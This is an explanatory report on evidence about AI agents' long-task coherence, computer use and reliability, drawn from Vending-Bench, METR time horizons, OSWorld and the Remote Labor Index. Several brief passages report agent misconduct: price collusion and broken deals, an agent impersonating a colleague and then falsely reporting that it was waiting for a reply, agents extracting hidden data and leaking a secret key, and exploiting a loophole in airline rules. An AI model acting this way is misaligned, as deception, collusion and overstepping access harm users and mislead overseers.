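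Andon Labs has since made the task harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds delays and suppliers who try to cheat the agent. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, mentions another variant in which several agents compete, each with one machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

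An agent that builds up a balance like that over a year, against competitors, has stayed on task, even if it fixed prices to do so. But an average can hide a run that collapsed, so the result doesn't show that breakdowns have disappeared. Agents could also earn much more. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy in the version without competitors would earn about $63,000 a year. It attributed the shortfall of late-2025 models to weak business analysis, and thought their coherence was improving.

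### How METR measures a time horizon

Vending-Bench holds the difficulty of each step down and makes the job long. METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead ranks tasks by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success, S, on a task that takes a person time t:

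S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting S to 80% gives a task length of h / 4^(1/β), the other figure METR reports.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

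A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than people who already know the code.

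The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-4's figure in the table comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. The figures for Claude Opus come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought more than 100 hours was more likely.

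| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The rise from one hour to 27 in 21 months is a doubling roughly every four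 and a half months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures were measured on different tasks.

### What the criticisms change

METR used an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its older set, because too few people had succeeded or the timings were unusable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested, and it could change the doubling time too.

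Nguyen and Fithian object to METR's use of human completion time as a scale of difficulty. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This mostly affects models of GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models they studied, their curves nearly match METR's, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. They warn that there could be another range of longer tasks that are about equally hard, which nobody has checked.

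The measured time horizon depends most on the choice of tasks. METR's set consists mainly of self-contained software problems that a program can mark. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the measurement to other work, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For video understanding, the time a human needs for a task hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed, so a horizon means little there.

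*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizon predicted on METR's tasks from a model's general ability was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizon from an index of model ability. Even so, "27 hours" can't be taken as a statement about 27-hour jobs in general. The criticisms don't overturn the finding that the horizon on checkable software tasks has grown very fast.

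A longer time horizon isn't direct evidence of better coherence, since it could rise just because a model knows more and needs fewer steps. To see whether agents lose coherence as they work, one would want to know how their risk of failure changes within a task. Ord, who had proposed that the risk is constant, concluded in 2026 that it falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, gives the same falling average, because the riskiest tasks fail first. This mixture fits the curve perfectly whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. When it is less than a quarter, as with GPT-5, a risk that rises within each task also fits perfectly.

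Zhao also tested whether the same first steps are harder when they begin a longer task. In four trials with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data that the longer version required in the prompt. The task was artificial and the models were not the best available, but the result supports the critics because making the task longer made its individual steps harder.

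### Pokémon and Bun

Two attempts to play Pokémon games show how agents have handled very long tasks outside the benchmarks. In February 2025, Anthropic began a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the year before, had never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further but spent days lost in Mt. Moon, an early cave. Claude's scaffold, the software connecting it to the game, gave it the screen and some facts from the game's memory, helped it walk to a chosen spot, and let it keep notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue that May, with more help from its scaffold.

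Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). A month later Fable, a newer Claude model, finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Cotra thought this was close to the time a ten-year-old would need, and counted it as fulfilling a forecast whose terms excluded special training and any scaffold more helpful than the one on Anthropic's stream. If every error were permanent, an agent would need an error rate below about one in 160,000 steps to have an even chance of lasting 112,000 steps, but a wrong turn in Pokémon usually does little more than waste time.

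The game is also decades old and the web is full of guides to it, so it is a poor test of learning on the job. Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, is a better test. Agents with a scaffold built for that game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Cotra judged this performance well below that of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

The second case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Nobody can read almost 49,000 lines of code a day, so the engineer presumably relied on running it. A port suits this approach well because the old program shows what the new one should do, Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code, and people had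 settled the design when they wrote the original.

It is also debatable whether a port is one long task. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra similarly thinks many large software projects are really bundles of jobs lasting a few weeks each. The port is strong evidence that agents can finish a huge project when it can be divided into checkable pieces, but weaker evidence that any single agent kept track of the whole project.

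### How agents stay on course, and where they drift

Context windows have grown from GPT-4's 8,000 tokens to hundreds of thousands or more, so an agent can keep more of the task in its context. When the window fills, the scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary, but the summary may omit a detail such as the noon deadline in the flight booking.

Agents can also write notes to a file and read them again after the original text has gone. Notes help only if the agent rereads them. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote a long report in its notepad every day and never looked at one again. A note can also preserve a mistake, because the agent that reads it later may have no sign that the note is wrong.

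Sub-agents also help, because each one takes a piece of the job from the main agent, works on it in a fresh context and returns only the result. Cotra thinks this suits big jobs better than small ones. Nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, but a month-long project often has parts that different workers can do at the same time. Dividing the work takes skill, and she guesses that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs the larger picture might take two months.

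Unlike these memory techniques, tests can reveal an agent's mistakes to it, which matters because agents are bad at noticing them on their own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the mistake before they failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

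In another record, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan itself was wrong, and the agent would have followed it again. Wang and colleagues found that outside checks would have addressed more of the failures. Examples of such checks are a separate judge that reads the evidence the agent neglected, or a rule that the agent must compare its beliefs with the actual state of its files and accounts.

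These numbers cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents fail. Most came from older systems such as Microsoft's Magentic-One. Some of the failures were unrelated to coherence. In one part of the collection, 26 of 58 runs ended when a content filter shut down the main agent and the scaffold then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

### Verdicts

Pokémon and the Bun port both give an agent frequent, checkable feedback. It can see whether a door opened or the code passed its tests, usually within minutes. Feedback is slower and harder to check when an agent organises a wedding for a hundred guests. If it misunderstands the caterer in March, the mistake may not show until June, and no program can test whether the seating plan is good.

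The claim that agents lose coherence over long tasks used to be true of tasks with frequent, checkable feedback, but it no longer is. It was true of Auto-GPT in 2023 and still true of every model in the first Vending-Bench paper in February 2025. By the middle of 2026, agents were finishing tasks of this kind over tens of thousands of steps, which refutes the stronger claim that language-model agents could never do so.

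The claim still holds for long tasks without such feedback, though the evidence is less direct. METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update found the newest models still lag on work that calls for judgement. As of August 2026, Cotra knew of no wedding that an agent had organised from start to finish, despite the obvious demand. Poor judgement and lost coherence are hard to tell apart in cases like these. Vending-Bench 2 falls between the two kinds of task, because the agent sees its balance every day but never learns whether a better plan existed. The best agents now keep the business going but earn less than half of what they could.

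## The claim that agents cannot operate computers

Most desk work is done through email, spreadsheets and booking pages, so an agent has to either use the screen as a person would or do the work without it.

### How an agent uses a screen

Each round begins with a view of the screen, usually a screenshot. A scaffold may add the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, boxes and labels that software provides for blind people's screen readers. A screenshot shows only what is visible without scrolling, and the tree leaves out any control that its programmer didn't describe.

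The agent then has to find the right element on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. A model working from a screenshot has to produce the element's coordinates, such as 812 pixels across and 446 down. In a crowded calendar, a small error can select Saturday's flight instead of Friday's.

Next the agent clicks or types. It may write a line of Python that moves the pointer, or use a tool its developer built for the purpose. By then the screenshot is at least a few seconds old. If the page was still loading, its buttons may have moved, or an advertisement may have covered one.

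Finally, the agent takes another screenshot and has to notice whether the action worked. After a missed click, the new screenshot can look almost the same as the old one, and an agent that assumes success will start typing the passenger's name when the name field isn't selected. Some scaffolds let the model send several actions at once, which saves time but prevents it from seeing the screen between them.

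### The drop-down menu

Cal Newport's 2025 example was ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. The options in such a menu are hidden until the agent clicks. Many websites build their own menus from ordinary page elements, and these menus may close when the pointer leaves them or scroll separately from the page. An agent can click where an option used to be, find the menu closed in the next screenshot, and start again. Repeated attempts like this may explain the fourteen minutes.

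The failure suggests that the agent was poor at recovering when stuck, because a person would have tried the arrow keys or another route long before fourteen minutes had passed. But one failure on one website is little evidence of how often agents fail at menus.

Critics had good reason to expect agents to struggle with graphical interfaces even as coding agents improved. A command line takes and returns text, which language models handle best, while a screen is a picture that keeps changing. But Karpathy's remark in October 2025 that agents "can't do computer use" doesn't specify a task. It could mean that agents can't click the right button, that they can't finish a two-minute job such as exporting a spreadsheet, or that they can't do an afternoon's work across several programs.

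### OSWorld and its human score

Measurements in 2024 supported the critics. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, released that April by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, set 369 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary software such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. People completed 72.36% of them, and the best model completed 12.24%. The researchers attributed the models' failures mainly to poor grounding and not knowing how the programs worked. OSWorld became the usual benchmark for computer use, and the scenario AI 2027 forecast scores on it.

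Most of the tasks are small. In a typical one, the agent has to fill the background of an open picture with green, which takes six actions. Epoch AI notes that only 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions, and its longest example is grading a pile of multiple-choice exams. About 8% of tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to say so. A program grades only the final state of the computer.

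The human score of 72% may seem low for work like this. The testers were college students, who took a median of two minutes per task. Some tasks took fifteen minutes, and Epoch AI suspects the students were learning unfamiliar programs as they went. It attributes their failures to some mixture of vague instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. An experienced office worker trying hard would probably have scored higher.

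Many of the tasks were faulty, even though the team had spent over 400 hours checking them before release. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes two months of repairs by about ten people, who worked through some 300 reported problems. Websites had started blocking automated visitors or changed their layout, so the marking programs looked for things that were no longer there. Other tasks penalised good answers. One task, changing a code editor's background, was marked impossible because the team hadn't thought of installing an extension.

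Scores rose quickly before and after the repair. The first row below uses the original tasks, and the others use the repaired version.

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the first tests | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1, a scaffold for reasoning models | 60.8% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

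When GPT-5.4 scored 75%, the website Future Humanism (2026) announced that it had beaten people. But the students had taken the original test, while GPT-5.4 took a repaired version that accepted some correct answers the original had marked wrong. XLANG Lab had made the same comparison in 2025, when it put the best system at 84.4% of human ability. For a fair comparison, people would need to take the repaired test. An agent that scores 86% has very likely surpassed the students, though perhaps not a skilled user.

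The repairs can't explain most of the rise. The students completed 72% of the original tasks, so at least that many were possible. The best model of 2024 therefore failed at least 60% of the benchmark's tasks even though they were possible.

A more serious doubt is that an agent can do about 45% of the tasks largely or wholly without the screen. Epoch AI found that models with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. It also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets during a task about extracting contact details.

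The newest scores mostly answer this doubt. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Fable 5's 86.0% among models that had no separate channel for code. Fable 5 could still have opened a terminal window and typed commands there. Suppose it did, and passed every one of the 45% of tasks where that helps. It must still have passed 41 of the remaining 55 in every hundred, or about three-quarters of the tasks that need real clicking. (This assumes that Epoch AI's classification still fits the tasks, which XLANG Lab keeps editing.)

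Models have also improved on tests of grounding alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate small elements in screenshots of professional software. The company's previous model scored 76.9%.

### The same task ten times

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. To find out, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) reran identical OSWorld tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same instruction.

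GPT-5's average success rate was about 58%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks. Instead, it completed many tasks reliably, never completed about a fifth, and completed a large group only some of the time.

The researchers tested three possible causes. One was randomness, both in the model's choice of tokens and in the computer. Making token choice deterministic raised consistency (the share of tasks completed on every attempt) for two small models and lowered it for a third, so random token choice was not the main cause. But purely cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%.

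The other two were ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. To test the first, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the marking program would check. To test the second, they kept the clearer instructions, added a plan drawn from the agent's earlier attempts, and revised that plan after another round. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three attempts.

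| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Clearer instructions and revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three agents, so part of their apparent unreliability came from OSWorld's wording. If a user says "align the first textbox to the right", an agent has to guess whether to move the box or the text inside it, and it may guess differently each time. The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often works through code, making changes that their tool for reviewing attempts could not detect.

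An ordinary user couldn't reproduce all of these gains, because the researchers could see the marking program when they wrote the instructions and knew which earlier attempts had succeeded when they drew up the plans. The models are also older than those at the top of the OSWorld table, and the higher average scores since then don't measure how many tasks the newer agents complete on every attempt.

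### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder benchmark of 108 workflows. According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete a workflow, some 48 times as long as the original tasks. The researchers built copies of 31 websites, including a bank and an email service, so that changes to real sites could not spoil the tasks. Messages can arrive partway through a task, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

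In one workflow, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in the email account, matches them to bank charges, and gets the employee's details from an old claim. A new email changes the task partway through. One document conflicts with the rest, so the agent should ask the user before submitting.

Marking programs check an average of 27 points per task. The partial score is the average credit earned across those points, while full completion requires all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the first tests, with 20.6% full completion and a 54.8% partial score. Its attempts averaged about $72 each, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks at about $25 an attempt.

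Agents did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although there were few tasks at each length.

But task length can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than either Opus tested here, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. If human working time were all that mattered, an agent like that should finish most 1.6-hour jobs. The agents also struggled with some workflows that people find easy. In a hotel booking, a pop-up drifts across the screen. The agent understands the page but is too slow to close the pop-up, because the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks where its screenshot showed it.

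Most of the failures had less to do with controlling the mouse than with meeting the task's requirements. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent was working. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's required layout but missed an approval that had come in. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. In a visa task with missing financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the form incomplete when they could have asked the user. Agents also forgot file names and formats that the instructions had specified, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

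GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from an application. Bypassing the interface can be sensible, and some developers now build it in. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, combines mouse actions with typed commands. But bypassing the interface can also do damage that a completion score doesn't reflect. One agent published a project with a secret access key still inside it, and another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio onto a computer that had 398 megabytes free.

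### Partial scores and full completion

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's table labels this a partial score, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. It should be compared with the 54.8% from June rather than the 20.6%, and even that comparison is inexact because the 54.8% covers the whole set of tasks.

When Yutori last updated its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) in September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, so newer results come mainly from the companies' own announcements. The table combines these with runs by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. The figures for Snorkel AI, Meta and Google come from the late-November version of a list kept by the software company Steel.dev.

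| System | Who ran it, and on what | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors, June tasks | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, August tasks | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline subset, best of three runs | 69.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | 72.6% | Not given |
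| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, corrected tasks | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, corrected tasks | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the highest figures of both kinds. Anthropic used the August tasks with further corrections by the benchmark's developers, and also fixed parts of the task set-up and marking itself. It warns that the results are not directly comparable with those on earlier releases. Opus 5 completed 39.6% of the tasks under these conditions and 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run. If the gap is the same for Fable 5.1, it would complete about a third of the tasks without the corrections. The corrections may well be right, in which case faults in the benchmark caused some of the failures counted against agents in the lower scores.

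The two newest rivals, Fable 5.1 and Astra, can also be roughly compared through Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 in Anthropic's partial scores, and Astra scored 2.4 points higher in OpenAI's, so the 77.9% and 72.6% probably reflect about the same ability. Astra's rate of full completion is unknown, but Opus 5 and Muse Spark, which had slightly lower partial scores, fully completed a little under a third of the tasks.

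The more relevant score depends on whether a person will check and finish the agent's work. If Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks and averaged 77.9% overall, it must have earned about 62% of the credit on the rest. A partly completed expense claim might save a lot of time for a user who planned to review it. If the user submitted it without checking, the finance department would return it. The critics were mostly arguing about whether agents could work unsupervised, so the full completion rate is the better test of their claim.

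### Verdicts

The claim that agents cannot find and use the controls on a computer screen at all is *refuted*. Karpathy's remark, taken literally, was already false in October 2025, because the best system had completed 61% of OSWorld's tasks three months earlier. The weaker claim that agents usually fail at basic control was true in early 2024 and *held to its date*. Agents still have trouble with moving targets such as the drifting pop-up.

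The claim that agents fail at most short computer tasks also *held to its date*. By July 2025 it was no longer true of the best systems, and by mid-2026 agents were scoring higher than the students. This verdict concerns average success on tasks of a few minutes in familiar kinds of software. GPT-5's results over ten attempts show that an agent that completes a task once may not complete it again.

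The claim that agents cannot be left to do hours of office work on a computer *still holds* if it means that they usually fail to complete the job. Even on Anthropic's corrected tasks, the best published result is 41.7%. The stronger claim that they can never complete such work is *refuted*, since they now complete a substantial minority of it. These tasks have no human success rate comparable to the students' 72%. Two people completed each workflow while checking it, but the team revised tasks and marking schemes where problems came up, so their success doesn't show how often a newcomer would pass all 27 or so checks.

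## The claim that agents are too unreliable for real work

An agent that finishes two in five office tasks is plainly unreliable, but critics have meant different things by the word. Marcus thinks agents fail because language models don't understand what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual scores hide how often agents fail. Karpathy thought agents lacked several abilities that any employee has.

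### What the critics meant

In August 2025 Marcus argued that agents imitate the words people use while doing a task but don't understand the task. He says an agent has "no concept of what it means to delete a database", so whether it deletes one depends mainly on what it happens to be imitating. This would make an agent's failures unpredictable as well as frequent. A person who makes small mistakes can still be trusted not to destroy the accounts, because they know what accounts are for. Marcus doubts that language models will ever be enough to build reliable agents without the world models he favours.

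He had evidence from the time. Agents in a simulated company built at Carnegie Mellon University failed at up to 70% of some kinds of task. In a large security test, 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the best-protected system. An attacker can keep trying, and 48 independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

Kapoor and Narayanan criticize how agents are measured. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that running a model several times could match elaborate agents on a set of programming problems, at a fraction of the cost. It also found that a leading agent on WebArena, a test of web browsing, relied on rules its developers had written for the benchmark's own websites, so its score overstated how useful it would be on other sites. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues,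 applied twelve measures of reliability to 14 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly while average accuracy rose a great deal.

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, and lacked computer use and lasting memory. He guessed it would be about a decade before a company would give an agent the work it now gives an employee or intern.

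His opinion of coding agents changed within months. In a January 2026 post, he said that he had written about 80% of his code himself in November, with the help of autocomplete, and that by December agents were writing about 80% of it. A month later, he wrote that coding agents had basically started working in December. He still advised people to watch them closely. He said the agents no longer made simple slips but did make subtle conceptual mistakes, like a hasty junior developer, often by assuming something and carrying on without asking. He did not use either post to withdraw his ten-year estimate, which concerned employees' work in general.

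### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate is an average over attempts. Consistency, written pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of k attempts. If the agent's chance of completing task i is pᵢ, then

success rate = average of pᵢ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

The two can differ enormously. Each agent in the table below has a success rate of 90%.

| How the failures fall | Succeeds in all eight runs | Succeeds in at least one of eight |
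|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of failure on every task | 43% of tasks | Almost all tasks |
| A 20% chance of failure on half the tasks, none on the rest | 58% | Almost all tasks |
| Certain failure on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 90% | 90% |

An agent that averages 90% success may therefore complete anywhere from 43% to 90% of tasks on all eight runs. At 90%, the failures all fall on the same tenth of tasks, so trying again never helps, but a user can learn which tasks those are and stop delegating them. At 43%, the failures are random, so trying again nearly always helps, but the user can't tell in advance which results will be wrong and has to check all of them.

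Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method's estimates are too high on average, because an agent that happens to do well in ten runs often has a true success rate somewhat below the observed rate.

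Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"). Their agents handled customer requests for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customer, and the agent had a rulebook and commands for changing orders or bookings. At the end of the conversation, a program compared the shop's or airline's database with the state it should have been in. Across repeated runs, the simulated customer made the same request in different words, much as real customers would.

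GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but only about a quarter of them on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only 2% on all eight. So the model could do some tasks reliably, but not enough for a company to put it in charge of refunds.

Rulebooks can also produce false failures. In November 2025, Anthropic described a case from a later version of the benchmark, in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules forbade this, so the agent was supposed to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed an upgrade to another cabin, after which the customer could change the flight. The marking program counted this as a failure. An airline might consider it good service or an abuse of the rules, so at least some "inconsistency" on such tests depends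 on gaps in the rulebook.

GPT-5's results varied over ten attempts at the same OSWorld tasks, which shows that inconsistency continued after GPT-4o. But failures follow more of a pattern than Marcus's argument would suggest. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* found that when models from two different companies failed the same task in tests on company policies, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. If the finding is right, many failures come from misreadings that models share, and a company could find them by testing an agent before letting it deal with customers.

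### Freelance projects

Unlike a customer-service simulation, most paid work has no rulebook and no correct final state. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the collection has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026).

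The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept.

In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* reported a highest rate of 2.5%, achieved by Manus. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Much of the work was below a professional standard, and many submissions were incomplete or in unusable files. The table shows how the best results have changed and how many projects each rate represents.

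| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | Early to mid-2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's first published rate was 16.1%, which covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The later figure implies that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

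The rise is large, though the numbers are small, but the agents of July 2026 were also tested under better conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, three times the usual limit. With this much support, it is hard to blame the remaining failures on a test setup that didn't bring out the agents' full abilities.

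In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept the ring as finished work, and said the same of Fable 5's advertisement for a tree-care company and its plans for a bathroom.

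An agent's chance of success on the index stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Agents take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. Giving agents shorter jobs is therefore not enough to make them reliable, although the time-horizon results might suggest that it is.

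The index sets a high standard. The professional's work passes by definition, and the index doesn't measure how often a second freelancer given the same brief would match it. That rate would be below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 16%.

### Office work at Epoch and OpenAI

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its employees marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 trial. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

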